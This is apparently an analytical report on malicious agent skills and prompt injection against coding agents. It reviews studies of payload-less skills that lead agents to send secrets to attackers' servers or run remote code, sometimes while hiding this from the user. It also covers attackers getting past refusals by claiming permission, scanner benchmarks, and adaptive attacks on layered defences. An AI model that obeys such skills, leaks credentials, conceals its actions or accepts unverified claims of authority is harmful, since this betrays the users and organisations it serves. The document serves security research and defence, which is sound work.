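A skill removes much of this advantage, because the user has told the agent to trust the hostile text, which no longer comes from a stranger's web page or email. Even Claude Haiku 4.5, the most resistant model in Skill-Inject, followed 8.5% of the plainly harmful instructions on a single attempt. Haiku 4.5 is older than the models in Gray Swan's test, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but one would expect the user's trust to raise the rate.

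### What attackers' prompt logs contain

Coding agents keep records of what people type into them, and attackers don't always delete these logs. Talos, Cisco's security research group, collected such logs from the machines of people it identifies as threat actors, who had been using tools including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, describes how they got past the models' refusals.

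Talos found that attackers mostly just claimed to have permission, without elaborate encoding or trickery, and that this was usually enough to get a model's help. In one case, a model objected to helping someone who ran denial-of-service attacks, which knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic, but only after the tools were finished. Biasini reports the same weakness across models and platforms.

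Refusals also did little to hold back the most skilled users, who pushed the models into producing sophisticated tools. Beginners ended up with malicious programs that worked but had few functions, and they lacked the knowledge to improve them.

This seems hard to reconcile with a refusal rate of 90%. Part of the explanation may be that someone who gave up after two refusals leaves little to find, while someone who succeeded may leave months of work, so the logs can't provide a refusal rate for attackers in general. The logs are also older than Fable 5.1, which came out after Talos published them in August 2026.

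The claim of permission itself may play a larger part. A test made up of requests that plainly break the rules doesn't measure what happens when the user adds an excuse. Mythos 5.1 refused more of the malicious requests than Opus 5, but Anthropic also found that it was somewhat more likely to accept claims of authorisation it couldn't verify. A model can therefore refuse more malicious requests while becoming easier to persuade. A reader of Talos's logs might reasonably expect how easily a model is persuaded to be the better predictor of how attackers will fare.

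Google's account of Gemini gives some support to the case for refusals. UNC795, a hacking group based in China, used Gemini several days a week to fix code, do research and develop tools for its intrusions. This activity set off Gemini's safety systems, and Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that Gemini did not comply when UNC795 tried to create capabilities that broke Google's rules.

Other cases in the same report are less encouraging. APT31, another group based in China, posed as a security researcher and told Gemini to analyse ways to break into specific American targets. APT42, which the Iranian government backs, used Gemini to write and debug code for malicious tools. Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind all this activity.

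Google and Talos also see different evidence. Google can observe requests to its own model, including those that failed, but only after something has drawn its attention to the user. Talos sees what ended up on the attacker's machine, whichever company's model produced it. Gemini's refusal of one group's requests is evidence that refusals can work against a persistent user, but only weak evidence that they usually do.

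### When a security tester asks for the same code

Companies pay security testers to break into their systems before criminals do. The testers need programs that scan networks, steal test credentials and exploit flaws, and an intruder may use identical ones. The difference is that the testers have the owner's permission, but an intruder can claim that too, and neither can prove it in a prompt.

Biasini regards this as the central problem for refusals. Refusing all such code would leave testers without help while attackers turned to other models, but accepting every user's explanation would help attackers directly. Improving the model's understanding of code doesn't solve the problem, because testers and attackers can give it the same code and the same explanation.

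Anthropic handles part of the problem outside the conversation. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity work, while organisations that do beneficial security research can apply for Mythos through a verification programme. A company can check who an applicant is and what they do, so the decision no longer depends on how persuasively someone writes to the model.

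Verification doesn't help much with payload-less attacks, because it establishes that the account holder is trustworthy, and in these attacks the account holder is the victim. A vetted tester who installed the setup skill might be easier to rob than a hobbyist, because the tester would have a genuine account, a legitimate reason for unusual commands and a model with looser safeguards.

Nor could a verification programme reserve the setup skill's code for specialists, because ordinary web development uses the same few lines.

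### Whether better-aligned models are easier to mislead

In their payload-less study, Liu and colleagues raise a more fundamental objection to training. They argue that heavily aligned models, meaning those whose behaviour closely matches what their developers want, are more vulnerable to payload-less skills, and call this the "Alignment-Security Paradox". In their view, RLHF teaches a model to follow complicated organisational rules, and this obedience can override its caution when the rules are malicious.

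Their main evidence is GPT-5.4 mini, which they describe as known for strong reasoning and alignment. It had the highest average rate of complete leaks. Averaging their other results over the three frameworks gives a less tidy picture:

| Model | All targeted secrets sent | Any data sent | Attacker's remote code run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 62.11% | 82.00% | 30.56% |
| GLM-5 | 52.45% | 76.78% | 25.88% |
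| MiniMax-M2.7 | 36.00% | 84.56% | 64.44% |

MiniMax-M2.7 was by far the most vulnerable on remote code, at more than twice GPT-5.4 mini's rate. If alignment made models generally more obedient to malicious skills, GPT-5.4 mini should have been the most vulnerable here too.

Counting partial leaks changes even the theft results. MiniMax-M2.7 sent something to the attacker's server slightly more often than GPT-5.4 mini did. But when it contacted the server, it delivered all the targeted secrets about 43% of the time, compared with about 76% for GPT-5.4 mini. Because MiniMax-M2.7 readily runs a stranger's code, misunderstanding is a more likely reason for its lower rate than caution.

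Liu and colleagues also explain the result partly by advanced models' ability to connect an abstract description to the exact system function that supplies the data. A model without that ability would leak less, however obedient it was. The result could therefore come from better alignment, better comprehension or both. The two tend to improve together because developers work on them at the same time.

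Comparing three models can't separate the two. The models come from different companies and differ in size, training data and safety training, and Liu and colleagues report no independent measurement of how aligned each one is. With only three, the model they consider best aligned would have the highest leak rate a third of the time by chance.

A sharper experiment would give the 12 skills to two versions of the same underlying model, one normal and one "helpful-only". Anthropic already makes helpful-only versions, which have less training against harmful behaviour, to find out what its models could do for an attacker. Researchers could also give both versions harmless copies of the instructions, with dummy values in place of secrets and a server that the user owns. A model that completed the harmless copy but stopped at the real one would be showing caution, while one that failed at both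 probably couldn't follow the instructions.

Recent Claude models provide some evidence against a general paradox, since alignment and resistance to injection improved together in one of them. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), that model had the best score to date on the company's automated alignment audit, which runs a model through thousands of simulated situations, and it resisted injection better than Opus 5. But the announcement concerns prompt injection, and a model that has learned to disregard hostile web pages may still obey a hostile skill.

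I find a narrower version of Liu and colleagues' claim hard to dismiss, though their data neither establish nor refute it. In this version, a model trained to follow its instructions carefully will also follow bad ones carefully if nothing marks them as bad. More obedience alone wouldn't help, so the developer would have to train the model to question instructions from a source it normally follows, and some of those questions would interrupt honest work.

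### Who gets to choose the model

An attacker who uses a model directly can switch to another if it refuses. Talos watched one attacker abandon a model with safety restrictions for an uncensored version, which completed the task. PROMPTLOCK ran its model locally, where no company could intervene. For attackers like these, a refusal causes some delay and perhaps worse results, if the replacement is a weaker model.

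Some attackers still use commercial models. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes Xanthorox, an underground service that claimed to be an independent model but relied on commercial ones whose restrictions its operators had bypassed. Such a service can offer customers only what it can get the commercial models to do, so better refusals could hurt its business.

Someone who publishes a malicious skill is in a weaker position, because the victim chose the model. The attacker can't swap it for an uncensored one without first gaining control of the victim's machine. The skill's text also has to work as written, because the attacker usually isn't there to claim permission or try another explanation if the model refuses. Refusals may therefore be more effective against payload-less attacks than Talos's logs suggest, since the people in those logs could try again after a refusal.

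An attacker's skill can reach thousands of users with different models, and it doesn't have to work on all of them. A Claude Code user who switches from GLM-5 to MiniMax-M2.7 for a long job, perhaps to save money, loses most of their protection against the remote-code skills in the payload-less study, even though the skill, the agent framework and every setting on the machine stay the same.

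## Can a harmful purpose be read from the instructions?

A model can refuse the setup skill only if it detects something wrong in the text, and the same limit applies to a classifier that reads skills before installation. Researchers disagree about how much of a harmful purpose can be inferred from the text.

Some hold that a capable reader can tell harmful instructions from ordinary ones, because a harmful skill requests something its advertised task doesn't need. Guo and colleagues, who built MalSkillBench, tend toward this view and argue that detectors should examine a skill's task together with the access it requests.

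Others reply that the same words can serve a harmful or a harmless purpose, as in the instruction to send diagnostic settings. Even a better reader can't tell what the settings contain or who owns the server if that information isn't in the text.

If a capable reader can recognize a harmful purpose from the instructions, scanners built on strong models should catch nearly all malicious skills without flagging harmless ones. But if malicious and harmless skills often use the same words, these scanners can catch the malicious ones only by flagging many harmless ones too.

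### Scanners tested on nearly 8,000 skills

MalSkillBench, published in June 2026, contains 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. The malicious skills are the 703 real ones from ClawHub, 27 from scanners' own test suites, and 3,214 that a model generated to cover attacks missing from the real sample. The generated skills carry the attack in code, in written instructions, or split between the two. Guo and colleagues ran each generated skill with a coding agent in a sandbox and kept it only if they could confirm the intended behaviour. The harmless skills are the most downloaded ones on ClawHub.

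They then tested 12 configurations of skill scanners, along with 11 tools designed for other jobs. These are some of the results:

| Scanner | Method | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full mode | Rules and a language model | 98.4% | 937 (23.4%) |
| Cisco, with a model | Rules and a language model | 92.7% | 1,465 (36.6%) |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Language model | 86.6% | 620 (15.5%) |
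| LLM Guard | Specialised classifiers | 44.6% | 1,215 (30.4%) |
| Cisco, static mode | Rules | 35.6% | 384 (9.6%) |
| Snyk Agent Scan | Rules | 28.7% | 82 (2.1%) |
| VirusTotal | Many antivirus engines | 21.6% | 4 (0.1%) |
| GuardDog | Rules for malicious code packages | 15.4% | 49 (1.2%) |
| DataSentinel | Prompt-injection detector | 99.7% | 3,979 (99.5%) |

No scanner both caught most attacks and raised few false alarms. The three scanners that use a general language model to read the skill caught most attacks but flagged between 15% and 37% of the harmless skills. Most rule-based scanners raised fewer false alarms but missed most attacks. DataSentinel, which looks for instructions where there should only be data, flagged almost everything because a skill is made of instructions.

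The gap between rule-based and model-based scanners was widest for attacks carried by instructions. Cisco's static scanner caught 18.7% of these attacks, its model-assisted scanner 83.1% and Sentry's full scanner 97.6%. Sentry's recall was only about two percentage points lower than on attacks carried by code, which doesn't match the abstract's claim that the strongest detector "collapses" on attacks carried by instructions. That description better fits AI-Infra-Guard, whose recall fell from 99.2% to 74.8%.

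Models can evidently find much in a skill's text that rules miss. But the false alarms are what we would expect if harmful and harmless skills often use the same words. Guo and colleagues explain that model-based scanners flag skills that install helper programs, run shell commands or request access tokens, which harmless skills also do.

### How the benchmark confirmed attacks made of text

The sandbox provides much firmer evidence about code than about instructions. Malicious code leaves a record of the files it opened and the addresses it contacted. For attacks carried by instructions, Guo and colleagues mostly relied on a second model to judge from the agent's output whether its behaviour had changed as the attacker intended.

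They also counted an attack as confirmed if the agent noticed the instruction and refused it. A refusal is reasonable evidence that the skill is malicious, and the labels look sound, since two researchers checked 300 generated skills by hand and agreed that all were malicious. But a refusal also shows that a model could recognise the skill as malicious, so including these skills probably makes the test easier for scanners that use a model.

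Most of the instruction attacks also differ in purpose from the setup skill. Of the 1,300 generated ones, 940 are meant to change the agent's role, rules, goals or answers, or to make it reveal its standing instructions. Only 81 are meant to steal data or credentials. At 97.6% recall, Sentry's scanner would have missed about 31 of the 1,300. If all of those were among the 81 theft skills, its recall on theft would be only about 62%. There is no particular reason to expect this, but the overall figure doesn't rule it out.

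### What the false alarms would mean in a marketplace

About half the skills in MalSkillBench are malicious, whereas in a real marketplace the share is far smaller. If *p* is the share of malicious skills, the share of a scanner's alarms that are correct is

correct alarms = (recall × *p*) / (recall × *p* + false-positive rate × (1 − *p*))

If 1% of the skills in a marketplace of 64,000, roughly the size of ClawHub, were malicious, there would be 640 malicious skills and 63,360 harmless ones. A scanner with the same recall and false-positive rate as Sentry's would flag about 630 of the malicious skills and 14,840 of the harmless ones, so only about 4% of its alarms would be correct. At ten minutes per alarm, one person would need more than a year of full-time work to review them all.

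At VirusTotal's rates, the scanner would flag about 138 malicious skills and 63 harmless ones. About 69% of its alarms would be correct, but it would miss about 500 malicious skills.

VirusTotal's low false-positive rate may partly reflect how the harmless skills were selected. They had already passed ClawHub's security screening, and ThreatDown's *Weaponizing autonomy* reports that OpenClaw, which runs ClawHub, has partnered with VirusTotal on skill security. If that partnership had already removed skills that VirusTotal flags, the sample would exclude VirusTotal's false alarms. ThreatDown also reports that some of ClawHub's most downloaded skills turned out to be malware in early 2026. Some of the 937 supposedly harmless skills that Sentry flagged may therefore have been malicious, but probably not many.

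VirusTotal's recall depends heavily on the kind of attack. It caught 87.9% of the 703 real malicious skills, most of which install existing malware, but only three of the 33 that steal credentials. It would be a poor choice for finding the setup skill, even though a marketplace that judged it by the attacks already in circulation would consider it one of the best scanners available.

The assumed rate of 1% is a guess, but reports from real marketplaces suggest it is plausible. ESET's *security in ai agent platforms* reports hundreds of malicious skills among more than 60,000 scanned. Guo and colleagues cite a count by the security company Snyk of 76 malicious payloads in 3,984 skills, or 1.9%. Even at that rate, less than 8% of the Sentry-like scanner's alarms would be correct. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports a critical security issue in 13.4%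 of skills, but that figure may include skills that honest authors made insecure by mistake.

If 1% of inputs are harmful, a scanner with Sentry's recall would need a false-positive rate just under 1% for half its alarms to be correct, and about 0.1% for nine in ten to be correct.

Guo and colleagues tried combining scanners, flagging a skill only when Sentry's full scanner or AI-Infra-Guard agreed with both a code-package scanner and a prompt-injection detector. This lowered the false-positive rate to between 1.2% and 1.6%, but recall fell to about 36%, so the combination missed most malicious skills.

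A newer scanner comes closer. In *Scan Before You Install*, Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues (2026) tested their scanner on 1,000 skills from MalSkillBench, half of them harmless. Their reported scores imply that it caught about 91% of the malicious skills and flagged about 1.2% of the harmless ones. In the illustrative marketplace, about 43% of its alarms would be correct.

Part of the improvement comes from having a second model check each suspicion before it is reported. This model has to quote evidence that the behaviour is part of the skill and exceeds what the user authorised. In one set of tests, the check reduced the false-positive rate from 33.5% to 4.6%. Many false alarms are therefore avoidable, rather than the result of harmful and harmless skills having the same text.

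But on the full version of another benchmark, SkillTrustBench, the same scanner flagged 7.06% of the harmless skills. At that rate, only about 12% of its alarms in the illustrative marketplace would be correct. A scanner's false-alarm rate evidently depends heavily on which harmless skills it scans.

### Why two scanners found nothing in the payload-less skills

The two scanners in the payload-less study, SkillScan and LLM Guard, detected none of its 12 skills. The scanners and skills behind Sentry's 97.6% were different, so the two results may not conflict.

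Neither scanner used a general language model to read the whole skill and compare its instructions with its stated purpose. SkillScan searches for patterns, as does Cisco's static scanner, which detected 18.7% of instruction attacks. If each of the 12 skills had that same chance of being detected, all 12 would escape about 8% of the time. A pattern-based scanner could therefore miss them all even if they were not unusually hard to detect.

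LLM Guard was tested in both studies, so its results give some idea of how much the choice of skills mattered. It caught 44.6% of the malicious skills in MalSkillBench. If it had the same chance of catching each payload-less skill, the probability of it missing all 12 would be less than one in a thousand, so those skills were almost certainly harder for it than a typical malicious skill in MalSkillBench. This is unsurprising, because more than half of MalSkillBench's malicious skills include harmful code, whereas Liu and colleagues left code out and wrote their skills to get past scanners.

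As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of a scanner like Sentry's on those 12 skills, or on others written to the same rules. The closest substitute is the 81 theft skills in MalSkillBench, but Guo and colleagues don't report a separate result for them.

Such a scanner would probably do better on the six skills designed to run remote code than on the six designed to steal secrets, which show fewer signs of an attack.

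### What malicious skills say in practice

VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) describes a much larger collection of 35,878 real skills submitted to the service. VirusTotal classed 6,637 of them as malicious, and 62% of those, or about 4,100, contained no malicious code; the harm was in their plain-language instructions.

Almost none of the real skills that Guo and colleagues studied relied on instructions alone. But their study started from published reports, whereas VirusTotal counted whatever people submitted, including some researchers' demonstrations.

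VirusTotal's "no malicious code" category is also broader than payload-less attacks, because it includes some instructions that tell the agent to download and run an attacker's script. The figure shows that harmful text is common among submitted skills. It doesn't show how often an agent wrote the payload or whether anyone fell victim to it.

According to VirusTotal, a person who read the files could see the harmful instruction or code in most of the malicious skills. Only 90 of them (1.4%) contained an instruction that the author had hidden from an ordinary view of the file. Reviewers can find many of these by inspecting the raw text.

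This result seems to support trusting a capable reader to recognise a harmful purpose, but the sample partly guarantees it because it includes only skills that VirusTotal's analysis recognised as malicious. A malicious skill that reads like honest advice would be counted among the other 29,241.

VirusTotal's low recall in MalSkillBench is consistent with this, because Guo and colleagues tested its collection of antivirus engines, which mainly recognise known malware. VirusTotal's *Code Insight + OpenClaw skill packages, Private Scanning + Livehunt Rules* (2026) describes another of its features, Code Insight, as evaluating what a skill actually does.

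Some of VirusTotal's examples are easy to judge. Four skills for configuring connections to online services tell the agent to send access keys to an outside address and not to mention the address to the user. An honest author would have little reason to hide the address.

Another skill, for writing sales emails, has the agent send a copy of every message and a research spreadsheet to an outside auditing address. A company might do the same to keep records. The skill's author hid the instruction, which is good evidence of bad intent, but the same instruction in plain view would be much harder to judge. VirusTotal also looked for skills that tell agents to act silently or write to their long-term memory. It gives no count because legitimate skills use similar phrases, and simple rules couldn't reliably tell them apart.

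Etteib and colleagues found a similar case in their marketplace scan. A skill for analysing stocks sent all its requests through an intermediary server, whose address and login details were in the skill's text. The attacker could read the requests and alter the replies. Many companies also route traffic through an intermediary, and the important difference is who runs it. The researchers' scanner also raised false alarms, including on test files containing fake passwords and skills that warned users about malware.

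That study's two reviewers may have disagreed about some skills because they defined "malicious" differently, especially for hacking tools. A scanner's score on the disputed skills depends on whose answer the test uses.

### Harm that the main text doesn't contain

Sometimes no single skill has a harmful purpose. Gandhi and colleagues describe a backup skill that copies login keys and cloud credentials into a shared folder, and a debugging skill by another author that uploads recent files from the same folder to a public site. An attacker who controls a web page that the agent reads could get it to run the first skill and then the second, publishing the keys.

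Their scanner looks for such combinations by working out which skills can pass files, settings or decisions to each other. On 1,325 sets of skills from a benchmark of these interactions, it caught 99.6% of the risky sets, and 98.7% of its alarms were correct. In separate tests, fixed rules alone found 54.7% of the risky sets, and adding connections proposed by a model raised this to 99.2%. A capable reader can therefore find harm that isn't apparent from one skill's text if it also sees the other skills. Among 1,587 real skills, the scanner found two risky combinations.

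An attacker can also put the instruction in an image. *MMSkillRisk* (2026) tested skills whose teaching images contain malicious instructions but whose text never states the harmful action. Across nine combinations of model and framework, agents carried out the harmful action in 43.1% of cases, compared with 26.7% when the same content was in the text.

Five skill scanners, run with their default settings, flagged 2.8–11.1% of the 36 compromised skills and 3.6–14.3% of the 28 clean ones. Each scanner flagged the same number of compromised skills as clean ones, between one and four of each. The researchers compared the alerts by hand and found that most concerned content already in the clean versions.

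These scanners mainly inspect text and code, and they missed the instructions because they didn't examine the images properly. Their failure shows little about whether a capable reader could have judged the instructions. In the seven combinations that the researchers examined more closely, the agent recognised the malicious content in 84.3% of cases and tried to carry it out in 42.1%. A scanner that gave the images to a similar model might therefore catch many of these skills, but the study didn't test one.

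### A test that could settle the disagreement

Researchers could start with pairs of skills that have identical text. In one, the support server belongs to the user's employer and the settings are harmless. In the other, the server belongs to a stranger and the settings include passwords. A scanner that reads only the text and gives consistent verdicts must flag both or neither, however good its model is. If researchers also tell the scanner who owns the server and what the settings contain, they can measure how much those facts improve its verdicts.

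But pairs constructed this way can't show how often real attackers can avoid leaving clues. To measure that, researchers would need to collect a varied set of payload-less skills by many authors and keep only those that got an agent to send test secrets to an unauthorised server. They would also need honest skills that send data out for good reasons, such as backups, error reports and company records, because using weather skills would make the test too easy.

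Model-based scanners and human experts would first judge every skill from its text alone, then again with the missing facts. The test would need about 3,000 harmless skills to show with 95% confidence that a scanner's false-positive rate was below 0.1%, even if the scanner raised no false alarms.

If the best scanners caught most working attacks from the text at that rate, a capable reader would be good enough for a marketplace, even though identical pairs can exist. If scanners and experts made many mistakes that disappeared once they had the missing facts, a stronger model would add little, and a company would do better to give its scanner a list of the servers it owns.

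## Do classifiers and refusals hold when the attacker adapts?

Most published detection and refusal rates come from fixed attacks written before the test began. Outside a test, an attacker whose malicious skill fails can reword it and try again. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and keeps changing the attack until it works. Researchers disagree about whether a defence that depends on a model's judgement can ever be reliable against such an attacker.

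The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in a July 2026 test of 129 browser scenarios with its safeguards on. The article also mentions that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. On the more pessimistic view, training and classifiers make an attack take more time and money, but an attacker willing to spend both still succeeds.

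Making attacks harder is still useful, because someone who wants a few access keys may give up after a day. But a company deciding whether to give an agent its production passwords needs to know whether determined attackers will fail or just take longer.

### Why a fixed set of attacks misleads

A fixed test set reuses texts that fooled an earlier model. Developers can study and train on similar texts before releasing the next model. A low attack success rate may then mean that the model has become hard to fool, or only that the attacks are out of date.

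Results on Gray Swan's injection benchmark show how much the choice of attacks can affect the measured success rate. In July, Anthropic reported that an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5. In September, it reported 4.8% for the same model on a version of the benchmark with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. The new attacks may not explain the whole increase, because in the September test a safety classifier could also pass some of Opus 5's requests to the older Opus 4.8.

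Success rates per attempt can also make a model sound safer than it is. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, an attacker has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts, just over 50% in 35, and about 87% in 100. If training lowers the rate to 0.1%, the chance falls to about 10% in 100 attempts but is 63% in 1,000.

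Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula can overstate or understate the danger. Suppose an attack always works in one scenario out of 50 and never works in the other 49. The average success rate is 2%, and repeating the attack doesn't raise it, so the formula overstates the danger. The formula understates the danger when the attacker learns from each failure, because later attempts are more likely to succeed than the first.

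The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan test in which strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The formula overstated the danger here because it assumes independent attempts, which would have given about 38% with ten and over 99% with 100. Some targets evidently resisted much better than others, but a user can't easily tell whether their own setup is one of the more resistant ones.

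### Twelve defences in 2025

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapt. Some of the defences were designed to stop prompt injection, and others to stop users from getting a model to break its rules. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. When the researchers tuned an attack to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

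Both refusal training and classifiers did badly against tuned attacks. Against one model trained to resist injected instructions, attacks from a standard test set succeeded 2% of the time, while the tuned attack succeeded 96% of the time. Tuned attacks also succeeded over 90% of the time against three of four classifiers that screen text, and 71% of the time against the fourth. Nasr and colleagues also held a contest in which more than 500 participants together found successful attacks in every case tested.

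Conditions favoured the attackers, who had plenty of computing power. The automated attack on the classifiers also received a confidence score after each attempt, which a commercial service could keep private. Keeping the workings of the defence secret helped only a little in the one case where this was measured, lowering the attack success rate from 95% to 76%.

These percentages are now mainly of historical interest, because the defences predate the models of 2026 and most of the classifiers were small. Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers worth using, because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attackers. The paper has influenced how developers test their models, and Anthropic cites it in both system cards when warning against relying on fixed attacks.

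### A public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a competition in which people attacked much stronger models. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user a final answer that didn't reveal it.

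Attacks on coding agents succeeded 2.51% of the time, less often than attacks on agents that used other tools or operated a graphical interface. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most resistant model overall. Only 0.5% of attacks on it succeeded, but participants found at least one successful attack in 13 of 37 scenarios. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% of attacks succeeded, with at least one success in all 37 scenarios.

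Successful attacks rose roughly in proportion to attempts for every model. If participants had been running out of ideas, the increase should have slowed. But participants could move freely between models and scenarios, so this doesn't show what would happen if one person kept attacking the same target.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn, because participants could read the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. That seems right for an average attacker with less information. It is less convincing for an expert, because the rates include failed attempts by beginners, and the researchers say a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results.

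### The same models against a stronger attacker

VentureBeat reports that in February 2026, all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6 in one coding test failed, even without extra safeguards. But when the model operated a graphical interface, 17.8% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%.

Results like the one for coding also depend on the attacker. Anthropic tests its coding agents with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that makes 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. For the September system card, Anthropic used the existing Shade and a new version that Gray Swan had trained longer on more varied attacks. It also tested each model with and without its probes for injected text.

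| Model | Existing Shade, no probes | New Shade, no probes | New Shade, with probes | Scenarios where the new Shade succeeded despite probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% | 39 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 19.47% | 15.76% | 36 of 40 without probes, 35 with them |

The new version of the attacker, Shade, raised the attack success rate against Opus 5 from under 3% to over 90%. Probes stopped about four fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but with 200 attempts per scenario, Shade still succeeded at least once in each of the 40 scenarios.

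Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded only after a safety classifier had passed the request to Opus 4.8, and none succeeded among the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This result may overstate Fable 5.1's resistance, because the classifier diverts requests that look like hacking and may have left it with the weaker attacks.

Anthropic regards the new test as a stress test rather than an estimate of real risk, because Gray Swan trained Shade on the same 40 scenarios it used. The test also used injected instructions rather than skills, and it doesn't cover Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026.

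### Repeated attempts with payload-less skills

Liu and colleagues tested repeated attempts with payload-less skills, though only the ones designed to run remote code. They took 60 cases that had failed in Claude Code and revised the skills over five rounds:

| Model | Best round | Worst round | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 31.67% (19 of 60) | 5.00% (3 of 60) | 28.33% (17 of 60) |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 18.33% (11 of 60) | 1.67% (1 of 60) | 6.67% (4 of 60) |

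Some of these successes might have occurred without any revision, since a model can respond differently to the same text. At the original success rates in Claude Code, rerunning 60 unchanged cases would give about two successes with GLM-5 and three with GPT-5.4 mini. The best rounds did much better than that, so the revisions probably helped, but the worst rounds and GPT-5.4 mini's last round were not clearly better than rerunning unchanged cases.

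The large swings suggest that a model's judgement can depend on wording that doesn't change the skill's purpose. If so, a model's refusal of one version is weak evidence that it will refuse the next. The swings also make the attacker's progress unpredictable, but the attacker can keep the best version.

Even if the 60 cases were independent, the best result for GLM-5 would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 21% to 44%. They probably weren't independent, because they came from at most six skills, and a change to one skill could affect many cases at once. That result is also the best of five rounds, so it probably includes some luck.

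Liu and colleagues don't report rerunning the unchanged skills or testing the best versions on new tasks. Their results therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from the revisions or whether it would carry over to other users. Five rounds are also too few to show whether further attempts would eventually succeed in nearly every case or stop helping.

### Attackers who cannot practise freely

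Anthropic points out that, unlike Shade, real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking, and each extra attempt makes them more likely to be detected. A provider that notices repeated attempts can block the account or the text, then train its next model to resist similar attacks.

Newer models sometimes resist an existing attacker much better than older ones. In Anthropic's July test, Shade succeeded in 7.03% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.56% against Opus 5. The rate for Opus 5 was higher in September, at 2.68%, probably because Opus 4.8 answered some requests in its place. Sonnet 5, for which Opus 4.8 answered no requests, had a rate of about 0.3% in both tests. But Opus 5 lost most of its advantage when it faced the new version of Shade.

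An attacker who writes a malicious skill can avoid some of these obstacles. Anyone can install the common agent frameworks, so the attacker can test the skill on a private copy with invented secrets, and the victim and the marketplace never see the failed versions. Each victim may encounter only the finished skill, in which case there are no repeated attempts to notice on that machine. The repeated-attempt formula then applies to the number of installations, so even a skill that rarely works will probably succeed against someone if enough people install it.

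However, practice is fully private only if the author also runs the model, because the provider of a commercial model receives the prompts from each test. An author could use an open-weight model, but the competition results suggest that this is poor preparation for attacking the most resistant models. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on other models, those that had worked on the open-weight Qwen3 VL succeeded 0% of the time against Opus 4.5 and 1% against Sonnet 4.5. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against the other models.

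If skills behave similarly, an author who wants to reach users of the most resistant models has to test attacks where the provider can watch. An author satisfied with reaching users of weaker models can test on a private copy, though a private copy can't reproduce every victim's files and tasks, or a company's list of permitted servers.

### Whether layers fail independently

Another reply is that an attack has to get past several checks. Claude Code's auto mode combines probes on incoming text with a classifier on outgoing actions, and Anthropic says an attack would have to defeat both independently. If each check misses 10% of attacks and the misses are unrelated, 1% of attacks get past both, but if both checks miss the same attacks, 10% still get through.

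Anthropic's results with the new Shade suggest that the probes and the models sometimes fail on the same attacks. If their errors were unrelated, the probes should have reduced every model's attack success rate by about the same proportion. Instead, they reduced it by 80% for Opus 5 and 61% for Fable 5, but only 19% for Sonnet 5. One explanation is that the probes often missed the same attacks that fooled Sonnet 5. Another is that the probes work better with some models than others.

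The payload-less study contains a similar hint, although six skills are too few to establish a pattern. LLM Guard flagged up to a third of the revised skills in two of GLM-5's rounds, including the one in which the success rate fell to 5.00%. It flagged none in the round with the highest success rate, so the scanner missed the versions that worked best on the model.

The best results for layered defences come from browser agents. In September, Anthropic made ten attack attempts in each of 110 scenarios with auto mode on. No attack succeeded against Fable 5.1, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, and one succeeded against Fable 5. But the testers reused attacks they had developed against the older Opus 4.7. The results show that these defences stop strong existing attacks, but they don't show whether the defences would stop someone who revised those attacks against auto mode.

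A marketplace scanner and the agent's model would process the same prose in the setup skill, so if one classifies a passage as routine, the other may too. A classifier that checks the agent's command uses different evidence, but all three may still lack information about who owns the support server. A list of approved servers would fail for different reasons.

### An evaluation that could settle the disagreement

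Researchers could give skilled attackers a current agent with all its defences on, a fixed budget, and the task of writing payload-less skills that steal test secrets. One group would practise on private copies of the agent. The other would work through a provider that could monitor them, close their accounts and update its defences. The difference between the groups' results would show how much protection comes from making practice difficult.

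The researchers would then run the finished skills on tasks and machines the attackers had never seen. To find out whether the layers fail together, they would record each check's decision even when another had already blocked the attack. They would also rerun unchanged skills to measure how much the results vary by chance, and include honest skills so that a defence couldn't score well by blocking everything.

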